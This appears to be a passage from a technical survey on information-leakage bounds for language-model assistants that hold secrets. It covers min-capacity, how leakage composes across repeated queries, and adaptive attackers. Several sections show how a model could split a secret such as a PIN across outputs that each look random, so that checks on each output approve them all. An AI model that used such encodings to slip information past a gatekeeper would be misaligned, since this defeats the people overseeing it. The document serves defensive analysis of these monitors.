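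These limits are all averages over the outputs, and Issa and colleagues state that their designer tolerates a very unlikely disclosure. The assistant that occasionally prints its whole access code therefore has a min-capacity of only 2.9 bits.

Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information a channel can have under any prior. In communication theory, it is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit messages reliably over a noisy line. Shannon capacity is never larger than min-capacity, and the two are equal for deterministic systems. For noisy systems, Shannon capacity can be much smaller. The system that reports a coin toss correctly 51% of the time has a Shannon capacity of about 0.0003 bits, roughly a hundredth of its min-capacity. Seeing the report raises an attacker's chance of guessing the toss from 50% to 51%, but a limit based on Shannon capacity would wrongly put the chance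 at no more than 50.01%.

Issa and colleagues explain the gap by noting that Shannon capacity counts only the information a receiver can reconstruct reliably. Someone sending a message needs that reliability, but an attacker can benefit from a small improvement in his odds of guessing correctly. Shannon capacity therefore does not reliably limit how much a system's outputs help an attacker guess when those outputs are partly random, as a language model's usually are.

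### Counting the possible answers of a language model

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and an answer has 100 of them, there are $100{,}000^{100}$, or $10^{500}$, possible answers. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 1,661, so one answer can leak at most 1,661 bits. Allowing shorter answers adds too few possibilities to change the figure.

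The true min-capacity may be much lower, but it is very hard to measure. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and also grows as the least likely secret becomes rarer. With $10^{500}$ outputs, no feasible amount of testing would be enough. Counting the possible outputs requires no samples and no knowledge of how the model works, and the resulting limit holds even if the secret is hidden in the model's choice of words.

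The count must include everything the recipient can observe. If he can also distinguish 1,000 different response times, the limit rises by 10 bits.

A limit of 1,661 bits does not protect a four-digit PIN. The PIN holds 13.3 bits and a single token can carry 16.6, so the model could disclose all four digits in its first token. A useful limit for such a small secret requires far fewer possible answers, which is why some designs restrict an agent to a short list of allowed answers. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", one answer can at most double the chance of guessing a random PIN, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

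A large secret takes many more answers to extract. A one-gigabyte database of random data, which nobody could compress or predict, holds 8 billion bits. The limits for separate answers add up over repeated queries, so at no more than 1,661 bits per answer, copying out the database would take at least about 4.8 million answers, or 13 years at 1,000 answers a day. An attacker who stopped after 4 million answers would still have more than a billion bits to guess.

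Most real databases are easier to copy because they contain repetition and facts that the attacker already knows. If he could compress the database to a tenth of its size, he would need only about 480,000 answers. He may also want only part of it, and one answer has room for about 200 bytes of uncompressed data, which is enough for a patient's name, address and diagnosis. Limiting the number of outputs can therefore prevent someone from quickly copying a large secret in full, but it does not protect a small secret, even one stored inside a large database.

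## Outputs that are harmless alone and revealing together

Upper limits on leakage that come from counting possible outputs always add up over repeated queries. Two answers with 100 possibilities each form 10,000 possible pairs, so the limit doubles from log₂ 100 bits to log₂ 10,000 bits. Actual leakage is less predictable. In *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) studied how to calculate the leakage of a large system from that of its parts. In one of their examples, two outputs leak nothing separately but reveal the whole secret together.

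### A coin toss that affects two outputs

The secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system tosses a fair coin and prints the result, r, as its first output. Its second output is the exclusive-or of r and the secret, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ.

| Secret | Coin (r) | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
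| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first output is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the secret. The second is 1 half the time, whichever value the secret has. Either output on its own therefore has a channel with two identical rows of 1/2 and 1/2. The column maxima add up to 1, and the min-capacity is log₂ 1 = 0. An attacker who sees both outputs only has to check whether they match. The channel for the pair is

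| Secret | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Here the column maxima add up to 2, so the min-capacity is 1 bit, which is the whole secret. Switching to mutual information would not help, because it is also 0 for each output and 1 bit for the pair. Each output satisfies noninterference on its own, so even a gatekeeper that could verify noninterference for every single output would approve both.

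The same thing can happen in ordinary prose. An assistant at a clinic has the records of two patients, Anna and Ben, and everyone knows that exactly one of them has diabetes. The assistant numbers the patients at random to protect their identities. It writes in one reply that patient 1 has diabetes, and in another that Anna is patient 1. Either reply alone leaves the chance that Anna has diabetes at 50%, but anyone who reads both knows that she does.

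Longer secrets can leak this way too. An assistant that holds the PIN 7305 could print a random number, 5820, and later print 3125, the last four digits of 5820 + 7305. Each number looks random by itself, but subtracting the first from the second, modulo 10,000, recovers the PIN.

Checking every pair of outputs would not be enough either. The system could toss two coins, print each result, and then print the exclusive-or of both coins and the secret. Any two of these three outputs are independent of the secret, but all three together reveal it. With enough coins, the same method gets past a check on groups of any fixed size.

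David Chaum's dining cryptographers' protocol uses this arithmetic to release one bit on purpose. *Composable Bounds on Information Flow from Distribution Differences* (Ando and Guttman, 2015) describes three cryptographers, A, B and C, who want to know whether one of them or their boss paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer paid if one did. Each pair tosses a coin that the third person cannot see. Everyone announces the exclusive-or of the two coins they can see, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. Each coin affects two announcements, so the coins cancel when the group takes the exclusive-or of all three, and the result is 1 only if a cryptographer paid.

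If A did not pay, only the coin that B and C tossed hides the payer from her, and the more predictable that coin is, the less the exclusive-or hides. With a fair coin, she learns nothing about which of them paid. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and B and C were equally likely to pay, she can name the payer correctly 90% of the time.

### A best guess that changes at the sixth answer

The total leakage from several outputs can also differ from the sum of their individual leakages when the outputs share no hidden coin. For example, a secret bit might be 0 with probability 0.9, and each answer might report it wrongly 40% of the time, with independent errors.

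Before any answer, the attacker's best guess is 0, and he is right 90% of the time. An answer of "1" is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the secret is 1 as it is if the secret is 0. The prior odds are 9 to 1 against the secret being 1. After $n$ answers of "1" in a row, the attacker should change his guess only if

$$1.5^n > 9$$

| Answers of "1" in a row | 1.5 to the power n | Probability that the secret is 1 |
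|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 27% |
| 4 | 5.06 | 36% |
| 5 | 7.59 | 46% |
| 6 | 11.39 | 56% |

Each answer of "0" cancels an answer of "1", so a mixed sequence is weaker evidence than an unbroken run of the same length. With up to five answers, the attacker's best guess is 0 whatever the answers are, so he is still right 90% of the time and min-entropy leakage is exactly zero. Leakage becomes positive at the sixth answer, because the attacker will switch his guess to 1 if all six answers are "1". This rarely happens, so his overall chance of being right rises only from 90% to 90.1%, a leakage of 0.0016 bits. A gatekeeper that measured each answer separately would record no leakage for any of the six, and therefore a total of zero.

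When answers are more accurate, fewer are needed to reach the threshold. Kawamoto and colleagues use the same prior with an error rate of 10%. One answer still leaks nothing, because an answer of "1" only brings the odds to even. Two answers raise the attacker's chance of guessing the secret from 90% to 97.2%, a leakage of 0.11 bits.

They also prove a limit on how far the joint min-entropy leakage can exceed the sum of the separate leakages when the errors are independent. For two outputs, the excess is at most log₂ of the ratio between the highest and lowest nonzero prior probabilities of a secret. Each further output raises the limit by the same amount. The limit is zero for a uniform prior. For the 90% prior and two outputs, it is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, far more than the actual excess of 0.11 bits.

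In both cases, the first answer already leaked information, although it did not change the best guess. At an error rate of 40%, one answer carries 0.011 bits of mutual information and has a min-capacity of 0.26 bits. Min-capacity is zero only if all rows of the channel are identical, so it is positive even for small leaks like these.

### Why min-capacities add

Two outputs are conditionally independent if, for someone who already knows the secret, seeing one output gives no further help in predicting the other:

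$$P(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x)$$

When this holds, the min-capacity of the pair is at most the sum of the separate min-capacities. Kawamoto and colleagues credit this rule to *Min-entropy as a resource* (Espinoza and Smith, 2013). The rule also covers an adaptive attacker, who chooses his second query after seeing the first output. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) uses the adaptive rule to study statisticians who choose each analysis of a data set after seeing the results of earlier ones.

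For the proof, let $k_1$ be the min-capacity of the first query and $k_2$ the largest min-capacity of any query the attacker could send next. Let $q(y_1)$ be the query he sends after seeing $y_1$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{y_1,y_2} \max_x P(y_1,y_2 \mid x)
&= \sum_{y_1}\sum_{y_2} \max_x P(y_1 \mid x)\,P_{q(y_1)}(y_2 \mid x) \\
&\le \sum_{y_1} \Big(\max_x P(y_1 \mid x)\Big) \sum_{y_2} \max_{x} P_{q(y_1)}(y_2 \mid x) \\
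&\le \sum_{y_1} \Big(\max_x P(y_1 \mid x)\Big)\, 2^{k_2} \\
&= 2^{k_1} \cdot 2^{k_2}
\end{aligned}
$$

The expression on the left is the sum of the column maxima for the pair of outputs. The first line uses conditional independence to split each entry into two factors. The second line maximizes each factor separately. This cannot make the total smaller, because the first line uses the same value of the secret for both factors. The inner sum is the sum of the column maxima for whichever query the attacker chose, which is at most $2^{k_2}$. The remaining sum over $y_1$ is $2^{k_1}$. Taking logarithms gives a limit of $k_1 + k_2$ bits. For a third query, we treat the first two outputs as a single output and repeat the argument.

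The sum is only an upper limit. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time has a min-capacity of 0.85 bits. Two such answers together also have a min-capacity of 0.85 bits, not 1.7, because the second either agrees with the first or leaves the attacker undecided. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) calls such addition rules "weak" composition theorems. In another example from Kawamoto and colleagues, the secret has three possible values with probabilities of 1%, 49% and 50%, and the attacker sees ten noisy outputs. The min-entropy leakage is 0.13 bits, but the min-capacities of the outputs add up to 4.1 bits. No system could leak more than 1 bit here, because the attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing right. Kawamoto and colleagues lower the limit to 0.74 bits by setting aside the 1% value and then allowing for the error this causes.

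Addition is most useful when the full channel is too big to calculate. Kawamoto and colleagues apply their bounds to Crowds, an anonymity protocol in which users forward each message through a random chain of other users. If users move and a route breaks, the sender has to build a new one, which gives an attacker another clue to the sender's identity. In their simulation of 25 users, one of them corrupt, the joint channel became impractically large after five runs, but they could still calculate bounds for nine runs. The outputs are conditionally independent given the sender and the network, because each run makes new random choices.

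Channels are in cascade when one step processes another's output and the attacker sees only the final result. The maximal leakage of the whole cascade is no more than that of either step, by a theorem that Esposito and colleagues cite.

### Two ways to account for the shared coin

The exclusive-or example breaks the proof's premise that the outputs are conditionally independent given the secret. If the secret is 0, each output is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, but the two outputs always match because both depend on the same coin. Under conditional independence, each of the four possible pairs would have probability 1/4, including the two mixed pairs that never occur.

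For mutual information, there is an exact formula for the difference this makes:

$$I(X;Y_1,Y_2) = I(X;Y_1) + I(X;Y_2) + I(Y_1;Y_2 \mid X) - I(Y_1;Y_2)$$

The third term measures how much one output reveals about the other to someone who already knows the secret. The last term subtracts the information the outputs share. In the exclusive-or example, the four terms are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so all the leakage comes from the outputs' dependence on each other given the secret. For a system that prints the secret bit twice, they are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which also gives a total of 1 bit. If the outputs are independent given the secret, the third term is zero, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the leakage from each output alone. Glukhov and co-authors also include a term for dependence in their limit on the leakage of hazardous knowledge.

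One repair is to count the coin as part of the secret. The secret then has four possible values, one for each combination of the original bit and r. Each value determines both outputs, so the outputs are conditionally independent and the proof applies. Each output now has a min-capacity of 1 bit, which gives a limit of 2 bits for the pair. Because min-capacity limits g-leakage for every nonnegative gain function, this limit also covers an attacker who cares only about the original bit, and who actually gains 1 bit.

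The disadvantage is that the first output now counts as leaking 1 bit, even though it is only a coin toss. But the secret only needs to include randomness that affects more than one output. If the system uses a coin for a single output and then discards it, the coin can stay in the channel's probabilities.

The other repair is to measure the second output in light of the first. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) splits the attacker's overall improvement into the factor by which the first output improves his chance of guessing and the further factor by which the second does. The total leakage is then at most the leakage of the first output plus the conditional leakage of the second, which Esposito and colleagues calculate as

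$$\log_2 \max_{y_1} \sum_{y_2} \max_{x} P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

where the inner maximum covers only secrets that are still possible after $y_1$. In the exclusive-or example, once the attacker has seen a 0, the second output is simply the secret. The column maxima add up to 2, so the second output leaks 1 bit and the total is 0 + 1 = 1. This rule does not require independence. Saeidian and colleagues prove a similar limit for pointwise scores, in which the second output may depend on both the secret and the first output. To use either rule, a gatekeeper needs to know how probable each output would be for every secret after everything that came before.

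### What a language model carries from one answer to the next

Boreale and Pampaloni build the premise of the addition rule into their model of an adaptive attacker by assuming that the system is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between queries that could affect its answers. A designer has to justify this assumption for a language model, because a deployed model can carry information between answers in at least three ways.

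Conversation memory is the most obvious case. Chat software normally sends the model the earlier messages with each new request, so the second reply depends on the first. If the attacker can see all of those messages, the proof still works, because we can treat the transcript as part of his next query. But $k_2$ then has to cover every transcript he could produce. A gatekeeper that measures the second reply as if it began a new conversation would be using the wrong channel. Hidden notes and hidden reasoning are harder to deal with. If the model privately picks a random number and uses it in two replies, the number plays the same role as the coin r, and rerunning the second query on the visible transcript alone may give the wrong probabilities.

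Shared context can link separate conversations. In the clinic example, the attacker could learn from one conversation that patient 1 has diabetes and from another that Anna is patient 1. A gatekeeper that reads each conversation in full would still approve both. Other people's data can have the same effect, even if the system uses no randomness. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and an attacker doesn't know how any of them voted. The attacker learns very little about Anna's vote from either the total number of yes votes or the total without Anna, but can subtract one from the other to get her vote. *3.2.4 Composition*, a text on data privacy, identifies dependencies between mechanisms as the root cause of such failures and recovers usable limits by bounding those dependencies.

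Common training matters most when the secret is something the model has memorised. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data could have produced many different models, but all the answers an attacker gets from one model come from the same training run. Suppose half of these possible models answer a certain type of yes-or-no question truthfully and the other half always reverse the answer. An answer about a private fact would then reveal nothing on its own. But an attacker could first ask a question of the same type whose answer is public, which would show how to interpret the answer about the private fact. Real models rarely behave this simply, but the attack that Fairoze and colleagues describe also begins with test queries about secrets the attacker already knows.

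The argument is easier if the secret is in the context and the model does not change. The designer can start each query in a new session, give the model no memory it can write to, and use new random numbers for every reply. The proof should then treat the entire private context as the secret, not just the PIN it contains, because any other part may influence several answers. For a memorised secret, the equivalent is to treat everything training put into the model as the secret. This is valid but usually too broad to give a better limit than counting the possible outputs.

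### What a check on each output can establish

Checking outputs one at a time can prove that a sequence leaks, because an attacker who has several outputs can ignore all but one of them. The whole sequence therefore gives him at least as good a chance of guessing the secret as any single output does. If a gatekeeper correctly finds that one reply discloses the PIN, the other replies cannot undo the disclosure.

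Limiting the leakage of each output does not by itself limit the leakage of the whole sequence. In the exclusive-or example, both outputs have a min-capacity of exactly zero, so no stricter threshold for individual outputs could have caught the leak. To establish a limit for the whole sequence, a designer needs to count the possible outputs, measure each output's leakage given the earlier ones, or show that the outputs are conditionally independent.

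The limit a designer can prove on what several outputs reveal together can depend heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose an attacker asks ten yes-or-no questions about a random four-digit PIN, and each answer is wrong 40% of the time. The min-capacity of each answer is log₂ 1.2 bits. If the errors are independent, ten answers can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing the PIN by at most 1.2¹⁰, from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. If the errors might depend on some hidden state, the designer can limit the multiplier only to the number of possible sequences of answers, which is 1,024. The designer can then prove only that the attacker's chance is at most 1,024 in 10,000, or about 10%.

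## How fast leakage grows with the number of queries

The addition rule gives a limit that rises with every query, but actual leakage grows more slowly as the attacker has less left to learn. Suppose a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the attacker asks for it repeatedly. Each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The attacker does best by guessing the value he has heard more often.

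After one answer, he is right 60% of the time. After three, he is right if at least two of them were correct, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The same calculation for other numbers of answers gives:

| Answers | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage | Sum of the min-capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 3 | 65% | 0.37 bits | 0.79 bits |
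| 4 | 65% | 0.37 bits | 1.05 bits |
| 11 | 75% | 0.59 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 101 | 98% | 0.97 bits | 26.6 bits |

The fourth answer doesn't help, because it can at most turn a majority into a tie. But it raises the sum of the min-capacities above 1 bit, which is all the secret contains, so from then on the addition rule gives no useful bound on the leakage of this secret.

If the attacker starts with a strong belief, leakage begins later, as it did for the bit that was 0 with 90% probability. His chance of being right still approaches 100%, but since it started at 90%, the total leakage can never exceed log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits.

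### The ceiling

An attacker can never distinguish two secrets whose rows in the channel are identical, because they produce every output with the same probability. If the rows differ at all, he can distinguish them with enough observations. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini, in *Asymptotic Information Leakage under One-Try Attacks*, use this to work out what happens when the attacker sees more and more independent runs with the same secret. They sort the possible secrets into groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$, so that two secrets belong to the same group exactly when their rows are identical. In the limit, the attacker knows the group and guesses its most probable member, so his chance of being right tends to

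$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{x \in C_i} P(x)$$

If all the secrets are equally likely, min-entropy leakage tends to log₂ $K$ bits, and no other prior gives a higher limit.

For example, an assistant might hold a random four-digit PIN and answer "Is the PIN even?" wrongly 40% of the time. The channel has 10,000 rows, but only two distinct ones. However many times an attacker repeats the question, his chance of guessing the PIN never exceeds 2 in 10,000. With a lower error rate, he would approach this limit in fewer queries, but the limit would be the same. Under noninterference, $K$ is 1 and the limit on leakage is zero.

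Boreale and colleagues apply the result to encryption software that runs longer when its private key contains more 1s. An attacker can learn about the key by timing the software. A defence called blinding randomises each message before processing, so the attacker does not know what the software is working on. Boreale and colleagues assume that, for any given message, the running time depends only on how many 1s the key contains. A 1,024-bit key can contain anywhere from 0 to 1,024 1s, so timing can separate the possible keys into at most 1,025 groups. Even unlimited timing measurements therefore leak at most log₂ 1,025 bits, or about 10 bits.

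Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, had concluded instead that blinding slows the leak but does not stop the complete information from coming out eventually. The 10-bit ceiling depends on the assumption that keys with the same number of 1s have identical timings. If the timings of two such keys differ even slightly, enough measurements will distinguish them. Backes and Köpf also point out that the number of measurements may be limited, for example by how many times a system reuses a session key. A designer who cannot make the rows identical may still be able to replace the secret before an attacker has taken enough measurements.

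Unlimited repetition also makes it easier to find the prior that maximizes the difference between the attacker's chances before and after seeing the outputs. This problem is NP-complete for a single output. Boreale and colleagues show that, in the limit, the same prior maximizes both the difference and the ratio. It gives probability $1/K$ to one member of each of the $K$ groups and zero to everything else, so the attacker's chance rises from $1/K$ to 1.

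Boreale and colleagues also extend the theorem to systems that reveal something at every step of a run. In their example, messages take random routes through a network, and eavesdroppers at a few compromised computers can tell only whether their own computer is holding the message at each moment. The secret is who sent the message and who will receive it. Two starting states belong to the same group if every possible sequence of observations is equally probable from both. There are infinitely many such sequences, but a procedure based on linear algebra finds the groups in at most as many rounds as the system has states.

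### How quickly leakage approaches the ceiling

The gap between the attacker's chance of success and its limit shrinks exponentially. For two secrets with rows $P$ and $Q$, the long-run rate is their Chernoff information:

$$C(P,Q) = -\min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \log_2 \sum_{y} P(y)^{\lambda}\, Q(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

An attacker who has seen many outputs guesses wrong only if the outputs fit the wrong secret at least as well as the right one. This is most likely to happen through a mix of outputs that fits both secrets equally well. Chernoff information measures how fast the probability of such a mix falls as the number of outputs grows. For the repeated bit, the mix is half 0s and half 1s.

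Because the errors for that bit are symmetrical, the minimum is at λ = 1/2. The sum is then 2√(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.98, and the Chernoff information is 0.029 bits. After many answers, each further answer multiplies the chance of a wrong guess by about 0.98, so the chance halves about every 34 answers. It falls somewhat faster at first.

With an error rate of 10%, the multiplier is 0.6, and a few answers are enough. With an error rate of 49%, it is 0.9998, and the attacker needs about 10,500 answers to be right 98% of the time. Each answer's advantage over a coin toss is then a tenth of what it is at a 40% error rate, and the attack takes about a hundred times as many queries. If two rows have no outputs in common, their Chernoff information is infinite, because one answer is enough to tell them apart.

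If there are more than two possible secrets, the pair with the smallest Chernoff information determines how fast leakage approaches its ceiling, because the attacker keeps confusing those two after he has separated all the others. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021) prove this for mutual information, Shannon capacity and maximal leakage in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*. The published version, *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures*, credits Kanaya and Han with the earlier result for mutual information. The measures have different ceilings but approach them at the same exponential rate, so choosing between Shannon's measure and Smith's makes no difference to the long-run speed.

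Taylor and colleagues explain why so many measures agree. They begin with scores for single outputs and propose five axioms:

- An output that leaves the attacker's beliefs unchanged scores zero.
- Learning the secret with certainty scores more than zero, unless he already knew it.
- Learning only that the output was one of several scores no more than the most revealing of them.
- Learning that the secret has an improbable value scores at least as much as learning that it has a more probable one.
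- When the attacker is already nearly certain of a value, becoming more certain of it raises the score.

They then build measures for the whole system by averaging functions of these scores. Under some further technical conditions, every such measure approaches its ceiling at least as fast as the rate set by the smallest Chernoff information. These measures include mutual information, maximal leakage, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage. For g-leakage, the proof gives only a minimum rate, and leakage to some attackers approaches the ceiling faster. For example, if the two hardest PINs to distinguish are 7304 and 7305, an attacker who wants only the first digit doesn't need to distinguish them.

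The score for the outputs an attacker has seen can fall as the attacker sees more of them, although average leakage never does. In a survey described by Taylor and colleagues, half the participants have a criminal record, and each published answer has a 1/6 chance of having been reversed. A reader who sees one "no" should be 5/6 sure that the participant has no record, which gives a score of 0.74 bits. If a second, independently altered copy of the answer is "yes", the reader is back at 50% and the score returns to zero.

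With enough outputs, the score settles at the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the prior probability of the true secret. In the earlier example, where the secret's three values have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the score tends to 0.74, 1.74 or 3.32 bits, depending on which value is the true one. Taylor and colleagues simulated this case, and the scores had visibly settled by the hundredth output. A designer who sets a pointwise limit below 0.74 bits cannot keep to it if an attacker can repeat the query indefinitely.

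### Long-run rates and real numbers of queries

These theorems describe leakage as the number of queries grows without limit, and they can be poor guides to leakage after 50 queries. Wu and colleagues warn that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of observations.

Boreale and colleagues apply their general bound to an example with 20 possible senders using Crowds, an anonymity protocol that forwards messages through random chains of users. When a corrupt user intercepts the message, it comes directly from the true sender 46.8% of the time and from each of the other 19 users 2.8% of the time. The bound guarantees that after 1,000 runs, an attacker has at most a 1% chance of naming the wrong sender.

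A direct calculation gives a much smaller number of runs. For any two senders, the sum in the Chernoff formula with λ = 1/2 is 0.733, so the chance that a particular innocent user looks at least as suspicious as the sender after $n$ runs is at most $0.733^n$. If all 20 users are equally likely to be the sender, the chance of a wrong guess is at most $19 \times 0.733^n$, which drops below 1% after 25 runs. A designer who treated 1,000 runs as safe would be badly wrong, because that figure is a number of runs that is certainly enough for the attacker.

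The slowest pair can also be irrelevant in practice. In another example from Boreale and colleagues, a secret has four possible values. s1 and s3 each have a probability of almost one half, and s2 and s4 each have a probability of one in a billion. The rows for s1 and s2 are identical, so the attacker can never detect s2. The rows for s3 and s4 differ by only 0.00001 in two entries, so he would need roughly 100 billion observations before the evidence for s4 outweighed its low prior. But if he ignores s4, his limiting chance of error rises only from one in a billion to two in a billion. Boreale and colleagues prove that his chance of error is within 1% of that figure after 350 observations.

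### Counting tallies instead of sequences

For any finite number of repetitions of the same query, there is a simple limit that does not require the designer to know the channel. If the runs are independent given the secret, the probability of a sequence of outputs depends only on how many times each output appears. With two outputs and a probability $p$ of "yes", every sequence with $k$ yeses in $n$ runs has probability

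$$p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Two sequences with the same number of yeses therefore lead to the same posterior, so the attacker loses no information by keeping only the count. The count from $n$ runs has $n+1$ possible values, so the runs together leak at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. For 1,000 runs, this limit is about 10 bits, whereas counting the possible sequences would give a limit of 1,000 bits.

If each run has $m$ possible outputs, the number of tallies is

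$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

For 1,000 runs, this limit allows about 19 bits with three possible outputs and 71 bits with ten. It grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. Once it exceeds log₂ $K$, the log₂ $K$ ceiling is the tighter limit, provided the designer can justify a value for $K$.

The column maxima give a tighter limit for two outputs. No secret can make a tally of $k$ yeses more probable than one whose chance of "yes" is exactly $k/n$. Adding up these largest possible probabilities gives

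$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k} \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k}$$

For 1,000 runs the sum is about 40, so the leakage is at most 5.3 bits. Asking an assistant the same yes-or-no question 1,000 times can therefore raise the chance of guessing a random PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 40 in 10,000, no matter how the answers depend on the PIN. Köpf and Smith (2010) proved tighter bounds on the min-entropy leakage of blinded encryption in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*. Smith and Smith (2017) studied the general problem of repeated runs in *Tight Bounds on Information Leakage from Repeated Independent Runs*.

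When the output is free text, counting tallies instead of sequences barely lowers the limit. With $10^{500}$ possible answers, 1,000 answers will usually all be different, so discarding their order removes only log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits, from the 1.66 million bits given by counting sequences.

### Attackers who change the question

Boreale and Pampaloni model an attacker who can ask different questions. Their system has a set of secrets, a set of possible outputs and a set of available queries, and each query has its own channel. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next query based on the outputs so far. A non-adaptive strategy is a list of queries that the attacker fixes in advance.

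Their results hold for any measure of uncertainty that is continuous and concave, including Shannon entropy, the chance of a wrong guess and the average number of guesses. Concavity ensures that an output never increases uncertainty on average. Min-entropy is not concave, but for a fixed prior, whatever lowers the chance of a wrong guess raises min-entropy leakage, so comparisons between strategies also hold for min-entropy leakage.

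Adaptive and non-adaptive attackers have the same limit on how much they can learn. Two secrets now belong to the same group if their rows are identical for every available query. An adaptive attacker can learn at most which group the secret is in, and a non-adaptive attacker can get arbitrarily close to that limit by repeating every query enough times. If the system is deterministic, sending each query once is enough.

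Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate this with ten anonymous hospital records. An attacker knows that one of them belongs to John Doe and can ask a truthful source for his postcode, age and discharge date. Records 1 and 2 match on all three, as do records 4 and 5, so the answers can divide the ten records into only eight groups. The attacker's chance of picking the right record can therefore rise from 10% to at most 80%.

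Adaptation can still save many queries. Suppose an attacker may ask only questions of the form "Is the PIN greater than 4999?", with any number in place of 4999, and always gets a true answer. If he halves the remaining range each time, he finds the PIN in at most 14 questions. If he has to write out his questions beforehand, he needs all 9,999 to be certain of finding it, because only one question separates each pair of neighbouring PINs. Boreale and Pampaloni give a similar example with a row of numbered envelopes. One contains a secret bit, and each of the others contains the number of the envelope with the bit. An adaptive attacker needs to open at most two, while someone who must choose in advance may have to open nearly all of them.

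The second result limits this saving. If an adaptive strategy lasts $n$ rounds and could use $h$ different queries, a fixed list that contains each of those queries $n$ times, $h \times n$ in total, leaks at least as much. Whatever path the adaptive attacker takes, all its queries are on the list, and their order doesn't matter because the system keeps no memory between them. For deterministic systems, a list of $h$ queries is enough, since repeating a query reveals nothing new. In the hospital example, an attacker with a fixed list needs at most three queries to match any adaptive strategy.

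### Finding the best strategy

An attacker with a limited number of queries wants to choose them well, and a designer who wants to know the worst case has to solve the same problem. Boreale and Pampaloni do this with a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of the best plan in terms of the best plan with one step fewer. Let $L_n(p)$ be the greatest leakage possible from $n$ queries when the attacker's current beliefs are $p$, with $L_0(p) = 0$. Then

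$$L_n(p) = \max_{a} \Big[ I_a(p) + \sum_{y} P_a(y)\, L_{n-1}(p^{a,y}) \Big]$$

Here $I_a(p)$ is the leakage from sending query $a$ once, $P_a(y)$ is the probability that it returns output $y$, and $p^{a,y}$ represents the attacker's updated beliefs after seeing $y$. The attacker works backwards, finding the best last query for every set of beliefs he might then hold and using these results to choose the query before it.

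An attacker has a 10% chance of guessing correctly about John Doe before any queries. Asking for his postcode first raises this to 30%, while asking for his age first raises it to 60%. Asking for both raises it to 80%, in either order. The second term of the equation accounts for this by including how much each query makes the next one more informative.

Boreale and Pampaloni also consider a source that reports the age with a random error of up to one year in either direction. The best two-query strategy then leaks about 2.4 bits of mutual information, compared with 2.9 bits without the error. The maximum leakage over any number of queries is still 2.9 bits, because an attacker who asked for the age repeatedly could average out independent errors.

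This method is practical for a small table, but each round multiplies the number of possible histories by the number of queries times the number of outputs. With 1,000 possible yes-or-no questions, ten rounds give about $10^{33}$ histories.

When there are too many queries to list, even deciding whether any single query leaks information can be intractable. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that this problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems). Their proof uses a system that holds one secret bit. It outputs the bit if the query satisfies a certain logical formula, and outputs 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any query leaks therefore means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Many systems will be easier to analyse than this one, but a designer cannot count on an efficient method that works for all of them.

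### When the queries are prompts

A language model accepts any text as a query, so there are as many possible 100-token prompts as 100-token answers, or $10^{500}$. The second result then shows that a fixed list of $10^{500} \times n$ prompts will do as well as $n$ adaptive ones, but that list is too long to be useful. Counting only the prompts that one strategy might use does not help much. If each answer is "yes" or "no", a ten-round strategy can include 1,023 different prompts, and the equivalent fixed list has 10,230 entries. If the answers are free text, the attacker's second prompt alone can depend on $10^{500}$ possible replies. A developer who tests a model with a fixed list of prompts therefore cannot use this theorem to predict how the model will fare against someone who reads each answer before writing the next prompt.

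The ceiling is not much help either, because it is probably the whole PIN. Two PINs are indistinguishable only if every prompt gives each answer the same probability whichever PIN is in the model's context. A language model calculates the probabilities of its words from all the text in its context, so exact equality is unlikely. Any protection has to come from slow leakage, and how slow it is depends on the most revealing prompts an attacker could find. Nobody can search all possible prompts for these, so estimates of how many queries an attack needs have to come from attacks on real models.

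## Leakage budgets: differential privacy, refusals and who is counted

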